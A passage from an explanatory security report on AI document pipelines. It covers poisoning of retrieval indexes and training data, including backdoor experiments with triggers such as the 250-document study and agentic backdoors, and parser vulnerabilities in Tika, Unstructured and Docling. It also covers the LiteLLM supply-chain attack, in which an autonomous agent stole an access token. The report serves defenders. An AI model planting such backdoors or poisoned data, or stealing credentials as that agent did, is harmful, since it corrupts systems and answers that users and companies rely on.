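The method also has a mathematical guarantee. If at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are hostile and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that any hostile document enters the chosen set shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method would work as long as fewer than half were hostile. PoisonedRAG exceeds both limits because its passages fill nearly all the places, so they form the agreeing majority and the method discards the genuine passage.

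This probably explains a much worse result from Jin and colleagues, who tested ReliabilityRAG in a system where about 95 per cent of the retrieved passages were hostile. The attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent without a defence. In their tests, the defence took 163 seconds per question on a single graphics card, about 20 times as long as an ordinary system.

Checking whether documents agree does not help when only one covers the question. If the false letter is the only text in the index that mentions the supplier's account, nothing contradicts it. If the genuine contract is there too, each document forms a set of one, and the method chooses between them by rank. Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where people have worked for decades to make rankings hard to manipulate. In a company index, rank may reflect only similarity to the question,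 which the attacker has tried to maximise. Breaking the tie with the source record would be safer.

Voting can also reject a true document. When the supplier really does change banks, the first letter about it will contradict every older invoice. Several documents that agree may also have the same author. Palanisamy and colleagues warn that Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many contributors, are a particular risk where several organisations share a system. Counting sources instead of documents would help only if the source records can distinguish one source from another.

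A low attack success rate does not prove that a defence leaves the answers correct. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's claim into some answers that would not otherwise have contained it. The defences also ranked differently depending on the criteria for judging an answer. A company choosing between products should therefore ask for results on clean questions as well as the number of attacks blocked.

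### Citations a reader can check

An assistant can cite the passage behind each statement so that readers can open the source and see who sent it. This works best when the citation gives the author, the date and how the document entered the archive, and when readers know where an authoritative answer should come from. For example, an accountant who sees that a supplier's new account number comes from a single recent email can call the supplier on a number already on file to confirm it.

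The citation rule that Guo and Wei tested against injected instructions does not stop false facts, because the planted letter supports the sentence that cites it. A citation shows only that the assistant has reported its source correctly. The check also fails if the reader does not open the source or cannot judge it independently, and a hurried reader may trust an answer more just because it has a citation.

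### Removing a planted document

An investigation often begins with one wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that repeats the search for the question behind that answer and flags the retrieved texts that appear to have caused the error. It sets those texts aside and searches again, because others then move up in the ranking, until it finds no poisoned text among the top results. This avoids examining the whole archive, but a document planted for a different question may never be retrieved.

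Most tracing methods judge whole passages, so an operator may delete useful text along with a false sentence, or leave part of the falsehood behind. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a method that aims to identify the exact characters responsible. This would matter if an attacker had changed one number in a genuine 40-page contract, where the right remedy is to restore the earlier version.

Deleting a false document may not remove it from the assistant's answers, because the index holds its own copy of the text. The operator should first block or correct the source, or the next scheduled update will index the file again. The operator then has to delete every chunk that came from the document, along with any stored answers and summaries based on it, which is straightforward only if each chunk carries the document's identifier. Afterwards, the operator should repeat the original question to confirm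 that the false passage no longer appears, and keep a copy of the document outside the searchable system as evidence.

The wrong answers will still be in people's emails, reports and payment orders. To find them, the company needs a log that records, for each answer, which chunks the model received, who asked and what the application did next. Searching the log for the planted chunks gives a list of answers that might be wrong. Rerunning those questions on the cleaned index helps show which answers the document changed, although a model's answers may also vary for other reasons. The company also needs to check payments directly against the supplier record.

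Such a log can contain confidential questions and answers, so it needs its own access limits and deletion date. If the company keeps log entries for 30 days and discovers the false letter after 90, it can remove the letter from the index but can no longer list everyone who received the wrong account number in the first two months.

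## Poisoned documents in a model's training data

Deleting a false document does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it, because the training changed the model's weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to teach a task, such as refusing dangerous requests or sorting invoices. Poisoned documents in either stage can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase.

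### The 250-document experiment

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this assumption up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

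The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

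The researchers then had the models continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger. The excerpts without it served as a control, since a model that always wrote badly would not have a backdoor. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor reliably in any model. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in every model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

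### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares their share of the training text for the smallest and largest models.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

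Because the attack takes a constant number of poisoned documents, developers can't protect a model by adding clean text. If it took a constant percentage of the training data instead, an attacker would need about 5,400 documents to affect the larger model. Extra text may also come from more websites where an attacker can publish. Developers should therefore judge a filter by how many poisoned documents it misses as well as the percentage it removes. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents, a filter that removes 95 per cent of them still lets 250 through.

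Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into a training set is harder, and Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments on web pages would reach the training data, using simulated comments instead of posting on real sites. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages in a large web archive. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though real sites may block much of it.

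### Larger models, harmful behaviour and later training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and today's leading models are much larger. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

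Souly and colleagues' main experiment did not test whether the backdoor survives safety training. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the open model Pythia and greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, unlike a developer who is unaware of a backdoor.

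Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survives later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer, with training that included safety training and practice with commands. The test requests contained a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. The model with 0.6 billion weights issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1 per cent of these requests, compared with 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion weights and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. The safety training and the practice with commands had little effect on the largest model's rate.

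A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but 0.1 per cent of this training text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, with a rarer trigger that was weaker from the start, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests. That figure comes from a single training run and gives no reason to think that 250 documents would be enough for this kind of attack. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment did not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

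Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger. After pretraining with 0.1 per cent poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the difference to 2.6 points, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model. One possible explanation is that the many ordinary questions in fine-tuning weaken a general preference, while a backdoor survives because its secret trigger rarely appears.

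Using a larger model does not protect against poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned examples faster.

### Models that document systems train themselves

Few companies pretrain a language model, but many train smaller models for their document pipelines. A classifier may sort incoming mail, and an extraction model may find the total and bank account on an invoice. According to *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), developers commonly build a text classifier by downloading a public model and fine-tuning it on a dataset, often one taken from the internet.

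Planting a backdoor takes even fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90 examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that poisoned 2 per cent, or about 90, of the 4,500 examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then overcame the refusals more than 90 per cent of the time. Later training on clean comparisons between better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor, but an invoice classifier may never go through that kind of training.

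A company that sells invoice-reading software might train one model on files from all its customers. The suppliers who wrote those invoices then contribute to the training data, and a poisoned batch from one customer can affect the others. When a clerk fixes a misread account number, the software may also save the correction as a training example. Anyone with a customer account can submit false corrections, which seem trustworthy because a person made them.

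Chatbot developers also train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the "love" reactions users gave its chatbot's answers. The researchers did not filter this data heavily and kept hostile examples. Users reacted to only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so a small group of determined users could supply a noticeable share of the reactions.

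Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much harm false ratings can do. They first put 200 poisoned examples directly into a set of 2,000, and the model chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. An ordinary user has less control, because they can only prompt the model and rate its answers. Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of such interactions were still enough to teach false facts. They used models with about 7 billion weights and simulated the feedback, so a commercial service that screens its ratings might be harder to influence.

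Embedding models usually come from public sources, and a company that downloads one can rarely inspect its training data. A backdoor in an embedding model could change which passages the system retrieves, even if the model that writes the answers worked correctly. The experiments above did not test embedding models, so they don't show how many poisoned documents this would take. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that someone who plants a backdoor in a public text-generating model can later use it to extract private examples that the new owner used to fine-tune the model.

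### Why a backdoor passes accuracy tests

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor because it measures the average result on typical documents, while a backdoor affects only documents with the trigger. Suppose an extraction model reads 9,900 of 10,000 test invoices correctly. If a backdoor made it misread two of those 9,900, its accuracy would fall from 99 to 98.98 per cent. Usually the test set would not contain the trigger at all.

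In experiments, poisoned models have performed nearly as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model of the same size. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024), poisoning 3 per cent of the training data made the trigger work every time in three types of classifier, while accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell by roughly 0.4 to 3.5 per cent, depending on the model.

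General tests can also miss poison that has no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) examined the effect of false medical statements in training data. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, putting misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a model's training data increased harmful answers by 4.8 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, but did not change the model's scores on standard language benchmarks.

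Alber and colleagues then checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. It depends on having such a database, and few companies have a comparable reference for everything in their archives.

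### Controls on the training data

The first control is to keep the same kind of source record for every training example as for a document in an index, including the account that made any correction. The developer can then limit how many examples each account contributes and, after discovering one of an attacker's examples, find the rest. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because 1 per cent of 100,000 corrections is 1,000, far more than the poisoning experiments needed.

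A developer also needs to know that the data has not changed since somebody approved it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Some public datasets contain only a list of web addresses, so anyone who later takes over an address can change what the next developer downloads. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about 60 dollars this way. If the publisher had stored a hash for each item, the developer's software could reject the altered ones.

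An attacker who can replace both the data and the list of hashes can defeat this check. A digital signature on the list prevents that, because only the holder of the publisher's private key can sign a new one. Neither control helps if the data was already poisoned when the publisher made the list, because they confirm only that the developer received the same data the publisher listed.

Screening the examples for suspicious content before training can remove duplicates, gibberish and bursts of similar corrections from one account. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls it impractical for experts to check all the text used to train an LLM. A company with 3,000 labelled invoices could have someone check them all, but that person may still miss poison in ordinary-looking text. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents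 written as normal prose were both harder to filter and more effective than imitation chat transcripts.

Training examples that seem harmless when tested separately can be dangerous when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model that was told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one mentioned the same name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, whose requests did not mention the name, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

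Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provided a contrast. In the poisoned set, the name and the task always occurred together, so the model had no reason to connect German with the name in particular. A developer who fine-tunes a trial model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore find no backdoor, yet still create one by training on the complete mixture. The final test has to use the model trained on that mixture.

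For that test, the developer should use documents that never enter training and that customers and other outsiders cannot alter. Reporting accuracy separately for each supplier and document type makes a narrow fault easier to notice. The developer can also change details that should not matter, such as a footer, and check that the extracted account number stays the same. No test can cover every trigger, so Hu and colleagues also recommend least privilege and checking a model's actions before they take effect.

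### Returning to an earlier model

A company that suspects a backdoor can immediately return to an earlier version of the model if it has kept one from before the poisoning. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. The estimate comes from hypothetical scenarios, but if it is roughly right, a company that retrains every month and keeps only three versions could find all three poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues also propose running old and new versions side by side and having a person examine the cases where they disagree. They have not tested this, and some disagreements will occur simply because the new model is better.

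The company then has to produce a clean replacement. No single weight holds the backdoor, so an engineer cannot simply delete it. One option is to train the model further on clean data, which in Souly and colleagues' experiments nearly eliminated a backdoor from a fine-tuned Llama model but weakened one in Pythia only slowly. If the company does not know the trigger, it also cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone.

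Retraining without the poisoned examples is more dependable. For a small classifier, this means removing the suspect account's corrections and repeating the fine-tuning from the original public model. This won't work if the public model itself was poisoned, because the fine-tuning would start from the same poisoned weights. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer might then have to pretrain the model from scratch. The company would normally switch to another model instead. Replacing an embedding model also means converting every stored chunk into a vector again, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

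## Security flaws in the software that reads files

Before a pipeline can index an invoice or train a model on it, a parser has to open the file, work out its structure and extract the text. If the parser has a security flaw, a specially made file may let its sender take control of the server or read its data before any model or injection classifier receives the text.

Parsers do complicated work on files from strangers. A PDF can contain fonts, images, forms and further files, and each format needs its own code, often from a different outside library. Apache Tika, a common choice, is a free toolkit that extracts text from almost any type of file. Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes, compliance tools and document ingestion pipelines among its uses. Apache Tika's *Security* records more than 50 past flaws in the toolkit and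 the libraries it depends on. Most let a file hang the parser, crash it or exhaust its memory, but a few exposed data or let an attacker run commands.

### Apache Tika and forms inside PDFs

Some PDFs contain a fillable form in XFA, a format that uses XML, a general way of labelling data in text. An XML document can refer to material stored elsewhere, and the software reading it may fetch that material and insert it. An attacker could use this to make the software fetch a private file from the server or contact another machine on the company's network. Tika had a flaw of this type in several of its parsers in versions up to 1.12, and another in its handling of XFA forms in all versions from 1.13 to 3.2.1.

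Akamai, an internet security company, says a server processing such a PDF could read internal files or send requests to other machines. The accounts department might see an ordinary invoice while the server opened a settings file containing a database password.

Two Amazon researchers, Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich, reported the flaw. On 20 August 2025, Allison (2025) announced it for the Tika project in *CVE-2025-54988* as a flaw in the PDF module and recommended version 3.2.2. The hostile form entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code and its fix were in a separate package, tika-core. An application was therefore still vulnerable if it used the new PDF module with an old tika-core, for instance because its developers had pinned the core to an older version. Allison (2025) explained this in *CVE-2025-66516* on 4 December, so for three and a half months a company could have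 updated the package named in the first notice and wrongly believed it was safe.

The December notice gave the same flaw a second number, CVE-2025-66516. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), the official catalogue record, lists three affected packages: tika-core from 1.13 to 3.2.1, the PDF module from 2.0.0 to 3.2.1, and the older tika-parsers package from 1.13 until 2.0.0. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, gives the same ranges. GCVE's *GHSA-F58C-GQ56-VJJF* (2025), a copy of a GitHub advisory, marks tika-parsers as fixed in 2.0.0, but a user who upgraded only to that version would still have a vulnerable tika-core. The complete fix requires tika-core 3.2.2 or later.

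The severity score depends on who calculated it. GitHub's advisory and *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rate the flaw 10.0 under version 4 of CVSS, which counts harm to other systems separately. OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives 9.8 under the older version 3.1. Apache's own 3.1 score in the MITRE record is 8.4. The last two scores differ only because 9.8 assumes an attack over a network and 8.4 assumes a local one. The 9.8 score fits a pipeline that accepts email, because a stranger can send the file from anywhere.

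### Unstructured and Docling

Unstructured is an open-source parser that developers use to prepare documents for AI systems. Attias (2026), in *DESTRUCTURED*, describes a flaw in how it handled Outlook messages. The library saved each attachment under the name the sender had given it, without checking that the name kept the file inside a temporary folder. An attacker could choose a name that made the library overwrite any file it had permission to change, which often leads to control of the machine. The attack works only if the pipeline has attachment processing switched on, according to Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment*. MITRE's official record, *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* (2026), gives the flaw, CVE-2025-64712, a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

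The second Unstructured flaw, CVE-2026-71428, involves web addresses rather than files. The library can fetch a page and extract its text, but it did not check where the address led. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71428 Detail* (2026), an attacker who controlled the address could make the server contact internal services, including the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give a machine temporary passwords. Unstructured returned the response as document text, so an application that displays extracted text would show it to the attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-71428* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.3. Companies that had installed version 0.18.18 to fix the attachment flaw were still exposed to this one.

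Docling's flaw, CVE-2026-44022, was in its support for LaTeX, a format for scientific papers in which a document can include images and text from other files. Docling did not check that those files were in the document's folder, so a hostile paper could add a private file from the server to the converted text. MITRE's *Docling* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.5, partly because it assumes a local attack that needs a person's help. Neither assumption fits a service that automatically converts uploaded files, and changing both would raise the score to 7.5.

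| Flaw | What an outsider could make the server do | Affected versions | Fixed in | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tika, CVE-2025-66516 | Read files, contact other machines | tika-core 1.13 to 3.2.1 | tika-core 3.2.2 | Public proof of concept, no known attacks (January 2026) |
| Unstructured, CVE-2025-64712 | Overwrite files | Before 0.18.18 | 0.18.18 | None known (February 2026) |
| Unstructured, CVE-2026-71428 | Contact internal addresses | 0.4.7 until 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 | Not on the US list of exploited flaws (September 2026) |
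| Docling, CVE-2026-44022 | Read files | 2.73.0 until 2.91.0 | 2.91.0 | None known (November 2026) |

Most of the evidence on exploitation comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds its assessments to the MITRE records. It assessed the Unstructured attachment flaw two hours after the record appeared and the Docling flaw a day after, too early to find much. Among later sources, vuln.today's *Unstructured* reports no known public exploit for the web address flaw, CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in Unstructured URL Partitioning* (2026) reports no CISA listing for it, and OffSeq found no report of attacks using the Docling flaw. An attack might also go unnoticed, since a parser opening one extra file leaves little trace.

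### The shared cause

In all four cases, a file or address from outside determined what the server opened. The parser had permission to read the server's files, write to its disk or contact neighbouring machines, and the outsider used that permission. This makes the parser a confused deputy, but of the ordinary kind that David C considers repairable. Docling now resolves each reference and blocks any that points outside the document's folder, according to OSV's *GHSA-2j5p-7p5m-cvqr* (2026). Unstructured moved its web requests into one shared piece of code, so a single check can cover them all.

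Each repair closes only one of the many routes through a parser, however. Two related flaws became public on 3 June 2026, the same day as the Docling advisory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44018* (2026) describes an XML fault, similar to the one in Tika, in another of Docling's formats. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44019* (2026) describes image references that could open local files. A company therefore needs some protection against parser flaws that nobody has found yet.

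### Why defences around the model come too late

An injection classifier examines text that the parser has already extracted, so a hostile file has had its effect before the classifier runs. The classifier may also find nothing suspicious, because in the Unstructured attachment flaw, for example, the hostile part was a filename and the message itself could have been harmless. Training the model to resist injections would not help either, because the attack does not involve a model. A filter on the assistant's answers might catch a password that the parser had copied into a document's text, but it could not restore an overwritten file or recall a request that had already been sent.

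Software that checks PDFs for hidden text may also have security flaws. It must open a file to render its pages for comparison or inspect its structure, so it needs the same protection as the main parser.

### Finding and updating every copy

Many companies use a parser without choosing it. Attias notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building AI applications, call Unstructured for the developer. About 10,000 files on GitHub use Unstructured directly, while about 100,000 use LangChain's document loaders. Only some of those loaders rely on Unstructured, but a company that searches its own code for the name could still miss many applications that contain it.

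A software bill of materials, which is an inventory of dependencies, should list the exact version of every package in the finished application, including indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages bring in. Even specialist tools can miss some. Atlassian's *XXE (XML External Entity Injection) Tika Dependency Vulnerability in Confluence Data Center* (2025) reports that the company had to issue a second round of updates for Confluence, its document-sharing product, because its scanner had overlooked an indirect dependency affected by the Tika flaw. Atlassian judged that its products did not use Tika in a way that allowed the known attack. Ease Solutions' *Security Vulnerability Notification CVE-2025-66516* describes a plug-in that had contained the flaw since September 2021. Its maker learned of this in December 2025 from an Atlassian scan.

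Companies that depend on a larger product must also wait for its supplier to provide a fix. On 7 April 2026, more than seven months after the first Tika advisory, IBM published a notice about another product containing Tika, according to the list of notices accompanying F5's *K000159609* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44022* lists the Docling fix as deferred for one component of its OpenShift AI platform.

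Companies should not rely on security announcements alone to decide when to update their software. Unstructured released the attachment fix on 7 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the flaw, but did not publish the details until 3 February because it was waiting for large customers to update the copies on their own servers. A company that routinely installed new releases would have had the fix almost three months before it learned of the danger. Installing every release immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes hijack a package, as they did with LiteLLM in March 2026.

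### Turning off unneeded formats

Disabling the formats and features a pipeline doesn't need prevents attackers from exploiting flaws in the code that handles them. An accounts department has little use for LaTeX, so disabling it in Docling would have removed the file-reading flaw without losing anything the department needed. A pipeline that needs only the body of each email could likewise have left attachment processing switched off in Unstructured.

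Removing support for a format is more disruptive when the format is common. Elastic (2025), which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, told customers who could not install its Tika update that they could delete the module that reads attachments, but their systems would then no longer accept PDF, Word or Excel files. To block a format, the operator has to remove or disable the code that reads it. Rejecting files by their extension is not enough, because Apache Tika's *Security Model* warns that an attacker can craft a file to defeat format detection.

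### Isolating the parser

Tika's developers tell users to assume that a hostile file may take over the parsing process. They recommend a sandbox, network isolation, resource limits and least privilege. A company can run the parser in a container or virtual machine that receives one file and returns its text. This environment holds no passwords, access keys or other customers' documents, and it has no network connection. The parser can write only to temporary storage, which the pipeline erases after each file. A separate program that contains no parser then adds the text to the index.

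With this arrangement, the malicious form in the Tika case could still make the parser look for a private file, but the container would hold no sensitive files, and any request to another machine would fail. The same protections apply to the Docling flaw, and Red Hat recommends that anyone who must process untrusted LaTeX strictly limit file access.

The attachment flaw in Unstructured could still let an attacker overwrite files inside the container and perhaps control the parser. The attacker could then falsify the text of the current document, but the damage would end when the pipeline erased the container. If the same container handled a thousand invoices before a restart, the attacker could read or alter the remaining invoices. Erasing the container after every file is therefore safer, though slower.

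The web address flaw is harder to contain because the feature was meant to fetch pages, which a parser without a network connection cannot do. A separate program can fetch the pages instead, with access to only approved sites or only public addresses, and pass them to the isolated parser. The network should enforce this restriction on every connection, because checking only the original address can fail if a permitted site redirects the request to an internal one.

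Elasticsearch provides evidence that isolation works in practice. Versions up to 8.17.8 contained the vulnerable Tika code, but they also ran the Java Security Manager, which restricts what each part of a program may do. Elastic reports that this prevented exploitation. The first affected version was 8.18.0, so customers on older versions were safer from this flaw than those who had upgraded. According to *CVE-2025-66516*, a discussion on Elastic's forum, the company has since removed broad privileges from the XML component in case a similar bug returns.

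Apache Tika recommends running the parser as a separate process so that a file that crashes it does not also bring down the search system. Tika's built-in version of this setup also limits memory and running time. But a separate process can still read the server's files and use its network unless the operator removes those rights, so Apache Tika also advises running the toolkit in a container or sandbox and giving any credentials it needs the fewest possible privileges.

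Isolating the parser does not make the extracted text safe. Tika passes on whatever the document contained, including hostile links and spreadsheet formulas, and its developers leave cleaning the output to the receiving application. An injected instruction would also leave the container as ordinary text and reach the model.

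## The LiteLLM package compromise of March 2026

The parser flaws were mistakes in legitimate software, but attackers can also put hostile code into a package, which a company then runs by installing an update. In March 2026 a criminal group did this to LiteLLM, a free package that many AI applications use to connect to language models.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

A document pipeline may use one company's model to read scanned pages, another's to produce embeddings and a third's to write answers, and each provider expects requests in its own format. LiteLLM lets the application send every request in one format and translates it for the chosen provider, so developers can change models without rewriting their code. The release notes for LiteLLM *v1.100.0* list text-recognition models as well as language models. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains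 that many teams run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that also sets budgets and keeps logs.

Each provider identifies its customers by an API key, a secret code sent with every request. The gateway needs a key for every provider it connects to, and anyone who steals these keys can use the models at the company's expense. LiteLLM also often runs alongside a company's other services. If the same machine holds the password for the document index or the cloud storage behind it, the thief may get the document archive too.

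Some companies have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the security company SOCRadar, lists several AI development tools that can install it as an indirect dependency, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI.

### From a security scanner to two malicious releases

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. In late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen the new ones.

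On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub to malicious code, so projects that used one of these labels to select an old and apparently safe version received that code instead.

LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its code for security problems. Its build system, which automatically tests the software and publishes releases, downloaded Trivy without specifying a version. Trivy ran in an environment that also held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python developers get packages. The malicious Trivy could read those credentials, which gave the attackers the means to publish their own releases of LiteLLM.

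The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained a program that stole credentials. In 1.82.7, it ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the program searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys used to log in to other servers, and secrets stored in environment variables, where many applications keep their API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. SOCRadar adds that if a machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers managed together), the program also tried to spread to the other servers in the cluster.

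LiteLLM found that the attackers had uploaded the files directly, bypassing its normal release process. The security company CloudSEK, however, reported that the poisoned build had published the files. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts described different stages of one attack, first the theft of the credential and then its use.

Engineers discovered the attack because a bug in the malware made it start so many processes that machines ran out of memory. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

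### How long the releases were available

PyPI's *Incident Report* records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. A user first reported them 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined them 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they did not specify a version and so took the newest.

That estimate comes from comparing two rates. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes average about 783 a minute, which is 46 per cent of LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. The result depends on that usual rate, which PyPI derived from a range of 15 to 20 million downloads a week. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives 3.4 million a day, or about 2,360 a minute, which would lower the unpinned share to a third. The number of downloads also does not equal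 the number of victims, because one build system may install the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM reported that the packages were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first user report after those 40 minutes would have ended. The download count does not fit the shorter period either, since 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions together. Snyk puts the exposure at about three hours. LiteLLM tells users to treat any unpinned installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which covers all three estimates.

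### What the August estimate counted

In August 2026 CloudSEK estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated sequences that test and publish code. CloudSEK had obtained files that the attackers captured, and it matched them to organisations by details such as machine names and programmers' email domains. "May have exposed" means that the collection included a file apparently from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used a stolen password or that every file contained one. In SOCRadar's list, one carmaker has 2,242 recorded runs and no captured secrets.

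CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the larger number counts captured files and theft events. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* applies it to pipelines instead, but a single pipeline can run hundreds of times and leave a file each time. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports a separate count by the security company Hudson Rock, which found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains. Only 118,829 of those files were records from build machines.

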